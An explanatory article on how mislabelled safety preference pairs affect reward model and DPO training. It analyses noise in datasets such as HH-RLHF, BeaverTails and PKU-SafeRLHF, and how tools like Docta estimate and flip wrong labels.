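# Finding and correcting mislabelled safety preferences in reward model training

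## How a reward model learns from safety labels, and what a wrong label does

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses, so that developers can train the language model to give responses people approve of. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. First, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair, and the reward model trains on many thousands of these pairs. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy, the language model that users will talk to, so that its responses earn high scores.

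A reward model learns about safety from preference pairs. Suppose a user asks how to synthesise methamphetamine, and one response lists the steps while the other declines. By the standard of a harmlessness dataset, the refusal should be the chosen response, and if enough pairs follow that standard, the policy will learn to decline. But an annotator can misread the question, hit the wrong button, or reward the first answer for being thorough. A pair is mislabelled when its chosen response is the worse one by the standard its dataset claims to apply. Cleaning means finding suspect pairs and then removing them, flipping them (swapping the chosen and rejected labels) or giving them less weight in training. How much cleaning helps depends on how much harm the wrong labels were doing, which depends on the formula used to train the reward model.

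### The loss, and a single wrong label

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model of paired comparisons that most reward models still use. It turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ, the logistic function, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both leaves the prediction unchanged, and a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another response to the same prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared such probabilities with the choices of Anthropic's annotators. The probabilities matched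 the choices very well for models trained only on helpfulness data, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair this comes down to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

r_chosen and r_rejected are the model's scores for the responses that the annotator marked chosen and rejected, and their difference is the reward gap. The logarithm is natural, and the minus sign makes the loss positive. The loss is small when the model agrees with the label and large when it disagrees. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. The network is usually a language model with one extra layer, which reads the last token of the response and outputs a single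 number. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes this standard design.

Each training step raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. Differentiating the loss shows that the size of this update is proportional to a gradient weight of 1 − σ(gap), which is the probability the model still gives to the opposite of the label. For a pair with a reward gap of 2, the loss is 0.127 and the gradient weight is 0.119, so the model has mostly learned the pair and further training on it has little effect. Flipping the label leaves the scores unchanged but makes the gap −2, which raises the loss to 2.127 and the weight to 0.881, so the wrong label produces an update about seven times as large as the right one did.

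The ratio between the two weights is e raised to the size of the gap, so it grows with the model's confidence. At a gap of 4, the ratio is about 55. The weight on a wrong label rises toward 1, but never exceeds it, as the model becomes more confident that the label is wrong. If many of the surprising labels were mistakes, one would want the weight to fall instead.

Some developers train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A common method is DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In ordinary RLHF, the policy maximises reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from a reference model, which is normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The exact solution is to multiply the reference model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β) and rescale. DPO rearranges this formula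 to express the reward in terms of its optimal policy. The reward equals β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's, so the Bradley-Terry loss can be computed from the policy and reference model alone. The gradient weight has the same form as before, so a wrong label has the same disproportionate effect, but it now acts on the policy itself, with no separate reward model to inspect.

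### Errors spread evenly, and errors in one place

A single wrong label rarely decides what a model learns about a kind of pair, because the model learns from many similar pairs at once. Suppose that careful annotators would all prefer response A in pairs of a certain kind, and that one label in ten is wrong. At a gap of 2, the nine correct labels push the gap up with a combined weight of 1.07, and the wrong one pushes it down with a weight of 0.88. The gap keeps growing until it reaches 2.20, where the two sides cancel.

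The general case takes one line of algebra. Let p be the share of careful annotators who would prefer A, and let ε be the noise rate, the probability that the recorded label differs from the true one. The share of recorded labels that favour A is then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

With enough data, the model fits σ(gap) = q, where the gap is A's score minus B's and q is the share of labels that prefer A. The fitted gap is therefore log(q / (1 − q)). If 95% of careful annotators would prefer A and 10% of labels flip at random, the recorded share is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. The fitted gap shrinks from 2.94 to 1.82, but A still scores higher than B. Random flips at rate ε multiply each share's distance from one half by (1 − 2ε). This factor is positive as long as ε is below one half, so the preferred response also keeps the higher score in every other kind of pair.

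This shrinkage weakens the policy's preference for the safer response and increases the amount of data needed. Under the exact solution above, with β set to 1, a policy trained on clean labels multiplies the odds of the safer response by 19 relative to the reference model, while one trained on the noisy labels multiplies them by about 6. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning from comparisons, proves for its own update rule that independent flips scale the expected update by 1 − 2ε and keep its direction, but do not reduce the variance that each label contributes. Because the noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of pairs, a trainer with a 10% noise rate would need about 1.6 times as many pairs to get as clear a signal as clean labels give, and about six times as many at 30%.

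Experiments are consistent with the algebra. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found that predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels, but did not cross it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that its scaling trend persisted when random noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels.

The same number of wrong labels could instead all fall on one type of request. For example, a dataset of 10,000 pairs might include 1,250 harmful requests framed as fiction, with flipped labels on 1,000 of them. The noise rate would still be 10% over the whole dataset, but 80% within the fiction requests.

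| Pairs | Noise rate | Recorded share for the safer response | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000, no errors | 0% | 95% | 2.94 |
| All 10,000, errors spread evenly | 10% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 1,250 fiction requests, errors concentrated there | 80% | 23% | −1.21 |
| The other 8,750 | 0% | 95% | 2.94 |

For fiction requests, the reward model now scores the harmful response higher than the safe one, so reinforcement learning will push the policy towards the harmful response. For all other requests, the model is better than the one with evenly spread errors, so an average over all prompts could easily look fine.

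Uneven label noise starts to do damage when errors outnumber correct labels on some recognisable kind of prompt. Real annotators probably err more on close calls than on obvious ones, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates this by flipping pairs with small margins more often. Such noise is uneven but mostly harmless. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* shows that if the noise rate depends only on how far apart the two options are, and stays below one half, the expected label still favours the better option. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) covers robots and racing games and uses a different loss, but its guarantee for noise that varies with the input also requires a rate below one half for every input when there are two possible labels.

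Wrong labels can concentrate on one kind of prompt when annotators share a misreading, whereas slips of the mouse can fall anywhere. If most annotators think any request framed as a story is harmless, their errors will all fall on those prompts, and hiring more annotators with the same view will not help. The argument assumes that the reward model can tell these prompts apart from the rest. If it could not, it would have to compromise between the two groups, and the errors would have the same effect as if they were spread evenly. A large language model easily recognises a story, so a more capable reward model is, if anything, more exposed to these errors. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives some empirical support for the contrast between scattered and concentrated errors. Randomly flipping the labels on 5% of training pairs barely changed its reward models' safety scores, while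 flipping the 5% that most strongly favoured safe behaviour lowered them by about 20 points.

### What the labels in the main datasets record

Most of the research on cleaning safety preferences uses a few public datasets, and their labels do not all answer the same question.

HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless) is a preference dataset from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and picked one of two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task they picked the more helpful reply. In the red-teaming task they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. That reply counts as the rejected one, since the harmlessness model in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives lower scores to more harmful replies. The core set has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Anthropic largely let the workers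 decide what "harmful" means. A red-teaming label records which of two replies one worker found more harmful, and the other reply may still be harmful.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Peking University, separates helpfulness from harmlessness. Annotators first marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses to each prompt once for each quality. The larger release has 333,963 safety labels and 361,903 comparisons for each ranking. The team also required safe responses always to rank above unsafe ones for harmlessness. Annotators could flag a safety label they thought was wrong, but under this rule an unflagged error can reverse several comparisons at once.

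The successor dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, with labels for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, and 166,800 preference comparisons. People and AI systems annotated the data jointly. Some comparisons judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, while others record a single overall choice that trades one against the other. The safer response may therefore lose an overall comparison without any mistake by the annotator. The harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, whose score rises with harm, so the "winning" response in the paper's notation is the more harmful one.

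WildGuardMix, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built in *WildGuard* to train a moderation tool, contains 92,000 labelled items rather than preference pairs. Each item has up to three labels, which record whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. GPT-4 checked the labels on the machine-written responses, and human annotators agreed with it on 82% to 95% of a 500-item sample, depending on the label. Many prompts come with both a refusal and a compliant answer, so a trainer can make pairs by choosing the refusal when the prompt is harmful and the compliant answer when it is not. One wrong prompt label then reverses the preference in every pair built on that prompt. Shi and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix together with PKU-SafeRLHF, about 102,000 pairs in all.

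Researchers usually use RewardBench, a test set for reward models (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), to check whether cleaning the labels has helped. Its safety subset has 740 items, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In 490 of them the right choice is to refuse: 100 are requests for dangerous content, 100 are requests for offensive content, 154 come from the XSTest dataset and 136 come from Do-Not-Answer. The other 250, also from XSTest, are harmless questions that contain alarming words and should be answered. They test for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A reward model that always scored the refusal higher would be right on 66% of the items.

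The reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen response higher, by any margin. A gap that shrinks from 2.94 to 1.82 therefore doesn't change the result, and the test detects a reversal only if it includes prompts of the affected kind. With 740 items, a score near 92% also has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so a gain of one or two points from a cleaning method could be due to chance.

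*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. Its safety part has 450 items, each with one right response among four, so guessing earns 25% rather than 50%. The best reward models scored above 96% on that part when the benchmark came out, which leaves little room for label cleaning to show an effect.

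## What counts as a wrong safety label, and how common it is

A pair can look wrong to someone training a safe model even though its annotator followed the instructions exactly. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, count a preference pair as low quality if its label is unreliable, or if the prompt or the responses are poor. That definition is suitable for deciding which pairs to discard, but deciding which to flip requires a narrower one, because flipping helps only if the "chosen" and "rejected" labels are swapped.

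### Five kinds of suspect pair

The simplest wrong label is a slip that reverses the preference between two responses. In one example from the annotation guide that Ji and colleagues published for PKU-SafeRLHF, a pupil asks how to use force against a classmate. One response tells him to bring an iron rod to a secluded alley, and the other declines and suggests a friendly conversation. According to the guide, the refusal is safer. An annotator who marks the first response as safer has made a mistake, and flipping the label corrects it.

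A response labelled "safer" can still be harmful. In another of the guide's examples, a user asks how to protest against the government. One response outlines an armed overthrow, while the other suggests posting misleading claims from fake accounts and then organising protests. The guide ranks the second response as safer but still rates it as moderate harm. The "safer" label is correct, and flipping it would teach a reward model to prefer the armed overthrow.

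Some labels record helpfulness but are later used as safety labels. The guide points out that accurate bomb-making instructions would be perfect for correctness, information and instruction-following, but poor for safety. An annotator judging helpfulness could therefore prefer them to a refusal without breaking any rule. A trainer who loads the helpfulness column as safety data gets a reversed pair. Loading the harmlessness column instead fixes this.

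The two responses in a pair can also both be harmful or both be safe. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF in which a user plans to rob a neighbour and asks whether to go late at night, and both responses help with the planning. In another example, a user wants more places to visit in San Diego, and one response suggests Legoland and the zoo while the other suggests shops and craft beer. The label on the San Diego pair may reflect someone's travel preferences, but it contains no information about safety.

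The hardest case is real disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response answers that there are none, and the other lists some. Careful annotators choose different responses, and more care won't settle the disagreement.

### The PiKacHHU audit

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) encountered several of these problems at once in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. To get clean pairs for DPO training, they started with 92,840 pairs, 43,452 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from the single-turn part of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to classify each response as safe or unsafe, and kept a pair only if the chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe. Only 10,931 pairs (11.8%) passed, and they released these as a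 dataset called PiKacHHU.

In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, and in HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe. Kumar and colleagues describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted" and write that the rejected response in HH-RLHF is frequently the safer one. If they were right, flipping most of the pairs would repair both datasets.

Their own totals suggest the opposite. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 17.8% of pairs had a safe chosen response. The filter kept the 16.0% that also had an unsafe rejected response, so both responses were safe in the other 1.8%. Only 2.1% of rejected responses were safe, so about 0.3% of pairs had an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one. The same subtraction works for HH-RLHF, assuming the filter dropped pairs for no other reason.

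| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, single-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe (reversed) | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |

The judge model found roughly 140 reversed pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and 900 in HH-RLHF. Almost all the other pairs that the filter removed contained two unsafe or two safe responses. The paper's example of the problem in PKU-SafeRLHF is a reversed pair, which is rare. The chosen response helps with hiding a licence plate to steal petrol, and the rejected one does not.

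The large share of doubly unsafe pairs follows from how Ji and colleagues made the dataset. They had language models write most of the prompts, with instructions to make them harmful. The responses came from Llama base models that the team had fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, not on safety data. Annotators had to choose the safer response even when both had the same severity level, unless the two were nearly identical, so "safer" only means safer than the other response in the pair.

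Kumar and colleagues do not say which PKU-SafeRLHF column they used or how they drew their subset. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) describes the dataset as 83,400 entries, each marked separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The low reversal rate suggests that Kumar and colleagues used the harmlessness column, since helpfulness annotators would more often prefer a detailed harmful answer to a refusal. They could also have used the dataset's own safety labels to select safe-versus-unsafe pairs. They do not report comparing those labels with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, which would have been a useful check.

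The missing detail matters more for HH-RLHF. Bai and colleagues gathered about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons over three rounds of collection, and the audit does not report how many of each are in its single-turn subset. If most came from the helpfulness task, where people asked for recipes and travel tips, then most pairs probably contain two safe responses.

The split also determines how to read the reversed pairs. They make up only 1.8% of the HH-RLHF subset, but 19% of the pairs in which the judge model found one safe and one unsafe response, compared with 2% of such pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. In the example Kumar and colleagues give, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The chosen response begins "Sure" and asks what the question is, while the rejected response declines. The label is arguable if this pair came from the helpfulness task,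 but probably a mistake if it came from red-teaming, where the worker was supposed to pick the more harmful reply. Anyone cleaning HH-RLHF should start with these few hundred pairs and check which task each one came from before flipping its label.

Kumar and colleagues measured the errors of their judge model, GPT-4o-mini, but on other material. Without seeing its verdicts, two of them labelled 200 language model responses to prompts from three safety benchmarks. Their labels matched the model's for 93% of the responses. GPT-4o-mini had classified 100 responses as safe and 100 as unsafe. The two researchers considered 13 of the first group unsafe and one of the second group safe.

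If those rates carried over to the preference pairs, the 82.2% figure would barely change, but about 1,400 of the chosen responses in PiKacHHU would be harmful. The estimate of reversed pairs would be less reliable, because a 1% error rate among the "unsafe" verdicts could mean that the judge model missed a safe rejected response in another 0.8% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, which is more than the 0.3% it found. "About 1% or less" is a fairer estimate. The judge model and PKU-SafeRLHF also use different standards. The judge model's policy covers dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, while PKU-SafeRLHF's categories also include copyright and privacy.

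Most of the discarded PKU-SafeRLHF pairs are still usable for training a reward model. A correctly ordered pair of harmful responses teaches the model which is worse, but not that a refusal would be better than both. The model has to learn that from other pairs or from the separate safety labels, which Ji and colleagues use in their cost model to push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. With DPO, a pair of harmful responses makes one more likely relative to the worse one, but does not show the policy how to refuse. The filter makes sense for Kumar and colleagues' purpose, but most of the pairs it removed were unsuitable for that purpose rather than mislabelled.

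### Six sources of unreliability

Yeh and colleagues asked a broader question about far fewer pairs. They sampled 80 pairs each from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, and three members of their lab relabelled them. Each labeller could answer that the chosen response was better, the rejected response was better, both were good or both were bad. Like Anthropic's crowdworkers, the labellers decided for themselves what "better" meant. By majority vote, the rejected response was better in 25% of the pairs, and both responses were bad in another 25%.

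The team then read the doubtful pairs alongside the annotators' notes and sorted the problems into six sources. The table shows each source's share of the pairs on which the three annotators tended to disagree, and of the pairs they rated "both are bad".

| Source | Example from HH-RLHF | Low-agreement pairs | "Both are bad" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | A user wants more ideas for dates, and the chosen response only talks about board games | 2% | 0% |
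| Subjective question with little context | More places to visit in San Diego | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | One response asks about the user's budget, the other names some reading apps at once | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | Two weak answers about meeting people in a new city, one perhaps slightly better | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both | Two responses that help to plan a burglary | 0% | 39% |
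| Misinformation or irrelevance in both | Two responses that miss the point of a joke | 4% | 36% |

Outright mistakes account for only 2% of the low-agreement pairs, but they should be concentrated among the pairs where the majority preferred the rejected response, because three careful people are likely to agree that a mistaken label is wrong. Yeh and colleagues do not break that group down by source. They also coded a pair as a mistake if the annotators had left no notes, on the grounds that this usually meant the mistake was obvious, though an annotator might also leave no notes because of tiredness.

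Both teams studied HH-RLHF, and one found 25% of pairs reversed while the other's totals imply 1.8%. The figures differ mostly because the teams asked different questions. The lab members behind the 25% figure compared the responses as a whole, so a dull answer could lose to a livelier one. GPT-4o-mini checked only whether each response was safe, so it could find a reversal only when one response was safe and the other was not. The 25% also comes from just 160 pairs, which gives it a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Neither number is the noise rate of the safety labels in HH-RLHF, so using either one in a training method that requires that rate would be a mistake.

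Yeh and colleagues argue that annotators who have no "both are bad" option must choose at random between two harmful responses, but this is only partly true of HH-RLHF. Anthropic's interface let workers say how strongly they preferred a response, and Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest preference, which should have removed some of the random choices. It would not remove a pair of harmful responses, such as two sets of burglary tips, if the worker strongly preferred one of them. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators could withdraw a pair if the question was highly subjective or the responses were almost the same.

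### How often annotators agree

Agreement rates are the most widely published evidence on label quality, and they are low for preferences. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 HH-RLHF comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%. Their largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor, because the model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

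One can turn an agreement rate into a noise rate by assuming that every pair has a true answer and that two annotators miss it independently, each with probability ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

An agreement rate of 63% gives a noise rate of about 25%. If the researchers were always right, every disagreement would be a crowdworker error, and the crowdworkers' noise rate would be 37%. The table applies the formula to HH-RLHF and to the crowdworker agreement rates that Ji and colleagues report for BeaverTails.

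| Dataset | Judgement | Agreement | Implied noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Which response is better | about 63% | 25% |
| BeaverTails | Which response is more helpful | 62.4% | 25% |
| BeaverTails | Which response is more harmless | 60.9% | 27% |
| BeaverTails | Whether one response is safe | 81.7% | 10% |

People agreed much more often about whether a response was safe than about which of two was safer, which makes sense if many comparisons were between two safe responses or two unsafe ones. A trainer who pairs responses labelled safe with responses labelled unsafe therefore starts with more reliable information than one who uses the harmlessness rankings. The weakness of the calculation is that it assumes there is a true answer, so it counts sincere differences in annotators' views about harm as noise.

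The higher agreement reported for PKU-SafeRLHF does not show that its labels are more accurate than those in BeaverTails. Ji and colleagues report agreement of 82% to 88% for every pairing of GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality inspectors, the project manager and researchers. But the annotators saw GPT-4's labels and analysis before they decided, so their judgements were not independent, and they may have agreed with its suggestions without thinking hard about them. Inspectors also sent back any batch that fell below a pass mark, which was 80% when GPT-4 did the checking and 85% when people did. An accepted batch could still contain a fair number of labels that its inspectors disputed.

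Written instructions probably raise agreement. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers used a shared codebook to label the human values in HH-RLHF. On 200 preferences that all five had coded separately, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three annotators in Yeh and colleagues' study, who used their own definitions of "better", scored 0.46 on a similar measure, Fleiss's kappa. The tasks were different, so the codebook may not explain the whole gap. The agreement a codebook produces is also useful only if the codebook describes the behaviour the trainer wants.

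### Disagreement or error

Calling all of this "noise" implies that someone made a mistake. One can object that people disagree about what is harmful, and that removing their disagreements from the labels imposes one group's view on everyone else.

The best evidence for the objection comes from DICES, a set of chatbot conversations in which people tried to provoke unsafe replies. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations. They recruited across age and racial groups, then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 still disagreed a great deal. In-house safety experts also rated the conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of cases. In 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe",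 and in 4% the reverse.

Careless mistakes cannot explain that result. If each of 104 raters independently made a mistake one time in five, the majority would almost never be wrong. The raters must have shared something that the experts did not, and the lopsided split suggests that it was a higher threshold for calling a conversation unsafe. The experts write the guidelines for safety raters, so they may have been applying rules that the crowd hadn't learned. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from rater error, poor task design and bad items. The 34% is specific to these conversations, which the team chose so that about half already had an "unsafe" label.

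Agreement also varied between groups. On one measure, Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than members of other racial groups did. A dataset's apparent noise rate therefore depends partly on who its developers hired. When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reviewed their workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. At that share, one person's idea of harm could noticeably affect the dataset.

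Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two general preference datasets in which several people labelled each pair. After excluding ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Most disagreements involved vague prompts or style, such as length and formatting. In MultiPref, a fifth of the disagreements involved two different refusals, and 5% involved a refusal and an answer. Mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts that some annotators missed, contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

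Reward model scores tend not to show these disagreements. When Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on the majority label, the gap between the two responses' scores was about as wide in disputed pairs as in pairs where everyone agreed. Training on every annotator's label did not fix this. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. A cleaning method that looks for labels to which the reward model gives a low probability will therefore tend to flag the minority's labels along with the mistakes. Algorithms that estimate a noise rate from the labels alone have the same problem.

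Removing a minority's labels could damage what a reward model learns about particular subjects. Yeh and colleagues cite PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, whose developers found that different groups talk to chatbots about different things. For example, women and non-binary people discussed LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people were more likely to discuss elections. If a group's dissenting labels are concentrated on the subjects it cares about, deleting them will especially affect what the model learns about those subjects.

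Some labels are wrong by the dataset's own written instructions, so they can be flipped without settling a moral question about harm. Under the PKU-SafeRLHF guide, a safe response to a dangerous question counts as safe. Annotators are supposed to choose the safer response, so an annotator who doesn't has made an error, even if he sincerely believes that the classmate deserved the iron rod. A BeaverTails pair is also mislabelled if an unsafe response outranks a safe one for harmlessness, and a short script can find such pairs.

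This test is only as good as the instructions annotators were given. Because Anthropic's workers used their own definitions of "harmful", a label in HH-RLHF is clearly wrong only where almost any reader would say so. To judge the other labels, a trainer first has to write a standard for people or a judge model to apply, which produces a newly labelled dataset rather than a corrected copy of the old one. Even the PKU-SafeRLHF guide, which requires annotators to rank two responses of equal severity, often gives them no rule for doing so, and a majority vote on such a pair only replaces one person's opinion with those of a few others.

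## Finding errors by comparing the labels of similar texts

Relabelling a large dataset by hand is expensive. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, spent roughly two million dollars labelling about two million comments for seven kinds of toxicity, with ten judgements per label at 1.5 cents each. A cheaper approach is to look for texts whose labels differ from those of similar texts. If nine requests for an undetectable poison are labelled harmful and a tenth, in nearly the same words, is labelled harmless, the tenth label is probably a mistake.

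*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) turned this idea into an open-source tool called Docta and used it to check the labels of several public safety datasets. In an earlier company blog post, *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, Mauck and Mueller (2023) ran a commercial error-finding tool on a single dataset, Anthropic's preference data.

### Estimating the noise from neighbouring labels

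Docta first uses an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds each text's two nearest neighbours, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between two lists.

The next step assumes that a text and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label, that annotators' mistakes on the three texts are independent given that label, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label, not on the particular text. (Methods for noise rates that vary by example drop the last assumption.) The three recorded labels can then be treated as labels from three separate annotators for one text, and we can work out how often annotators are wrong from how often the labels agree.

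Suppose a dataset has 10,000 texts, of which 6,000 are truly safe. Annotators label 10% of the safe texts unsafe and 20% of the unsafe texts safe. These error rates form the transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that each true label is recorded as each possible label:

| | Recorded safe | Recorded unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Truly unsafe | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Docta has to recover this matrix from the recorded labels alone. Let p be the share of texts that are truly safe, a the probability that a safe text is recorded as safe, and b the probability that an unsafe text is recorded as safe.

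| What Docta counts | Expected share | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Texts labelled safe | pa + (1 − p)b | 6,200 |
| Texts labelled safe whose nearest neighbour is also labelled safe | pa² + (1 − p)b² | 5,020 |
| Texts labelled safe whose two nearest neighbours are both labelled safe | pa³ + (1 − p)b³ | 4,406 |

The first two counts are not enough to determine p, a and b. They would be the same if half the texts were safe, with a at 96% and b at 28%, but the third count would then be 4,571. All three counts together give p = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. The equations also have a second solution, with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped, so one has to assume that the labels are right more often than wrong. Counts from real data never fit the equations exactly, so Docta searches for the values that come closest.

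Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, devised this estimator for images and proved that triples are sufficient. They preferred it to a majority vote among the three labels because the vote is wrong whenever both neighbours are mislabelled, while the equations account for that possibility.

Docta condenses the matrix into a single score, data credibility:

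credibility = 1 − ‖T − I‖ / √(2K)

T is the transition matrix, I is the matrix for perfect labels (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), K is the number of possible labels, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, T − I has the entries −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2, so ‖T − I‖ is 0.316. Dividing by √4 and subtracting from 1 gives a credibility of 0.84. Perfect labels score 1, labels chosen by coin flip score 0.5, and labels that are always wrong score 0.

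### Choosing which labels to flag

The matrix gives the number of errors but does not identify them. For that, Docta uses a scoring rule from Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021), in *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*. It looks at a larger group of neighbours, ten in that paper's experiments, and works out the share with each label. With two possible labels, the score of a text is

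score = s / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

where s is the share of neighbours whose label matches the text's own. A text labelled unsafe with nine unsafe neighbours out of ten scores 0.99, and one with three scores 0.39. The square root matters only when there are three or more labels. With two, ranking texts by this score is the same as ranking them by s.

Bayes' rule then sets the number to flag. In the example, 3,800 texts are labelled unsafe, and the probability that one of them is truly safe is

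0.6 × 0.1 / 0.38 = 15.8%

Docta therefore flags the 600 lowest-scoring texts among those labelled unsafe. The same calculation for texts labelled safe gives 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.62, or 12.9%, so Docta flags 800 of those 6,200 texts. The total of 1,400 equals the true number of errors, but the flagged texts are the mislabelled ones only if every wrong label scores lower than every right one. Docta then flips the flagged labels.

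### What the audit found

Zhu, Wang and colleagues applied Docta to 11 datasets and changed 6.16% of the labels on average. Seven of the datasets use the same collection of comments, each with a different Jigsaw label, and the share of labels changed in them ranged from 2.2% to 5.7%. The other four contain conversations with AI systems, and the average share changed was 9.7%.

| Dataset | Labels changed | Estimated error rate, harmless texts | Estimated error rate, harmful texts | Credibility before | Credibility after |
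|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 6.96% | 15.4% | 11.1% | 0.866 | 0.924 |
| SafeRLHF | 4.46% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 0.884 | 0.928 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 15.11% | 49.8% | 50.2% | 0.500 | 0.767 |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 12.36% | 17.4% | 18.7% | 0.819 | 0.875 |

The first column is not an estimate of the noise rate. The estimated matrix implies an overall noise rate between 11.1% and 15.4%, depending on the mix of safe and unsafe texts in BeaverTails, and the Bayes threshold should flag that share of the labels. Docta changed about half as many. Zhu, Wang and colleagues describe the cleaning as conservative, which is consistent with the number of labels changed but not with the threshold as they define it.

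For BeaverTails, the higher range is more believable. A human check of a small sample found that about 10.7% of its labels were wrong, and the annotator agreement rates published by Ji and colleagues also imply an error rate of about 10%. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that language models used as annotators disagree with one another on 10% to 20% of BeaverTails items, though some of that disagreement is about what counts as harmful.

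The rise in credibility after cleaning is weak evidence that the cleaning worked. Docta flips labels to match their neighbours and then measures credibility by how well neighbouring labels match, so the score would tend to rise even if many of the flips were wrong.

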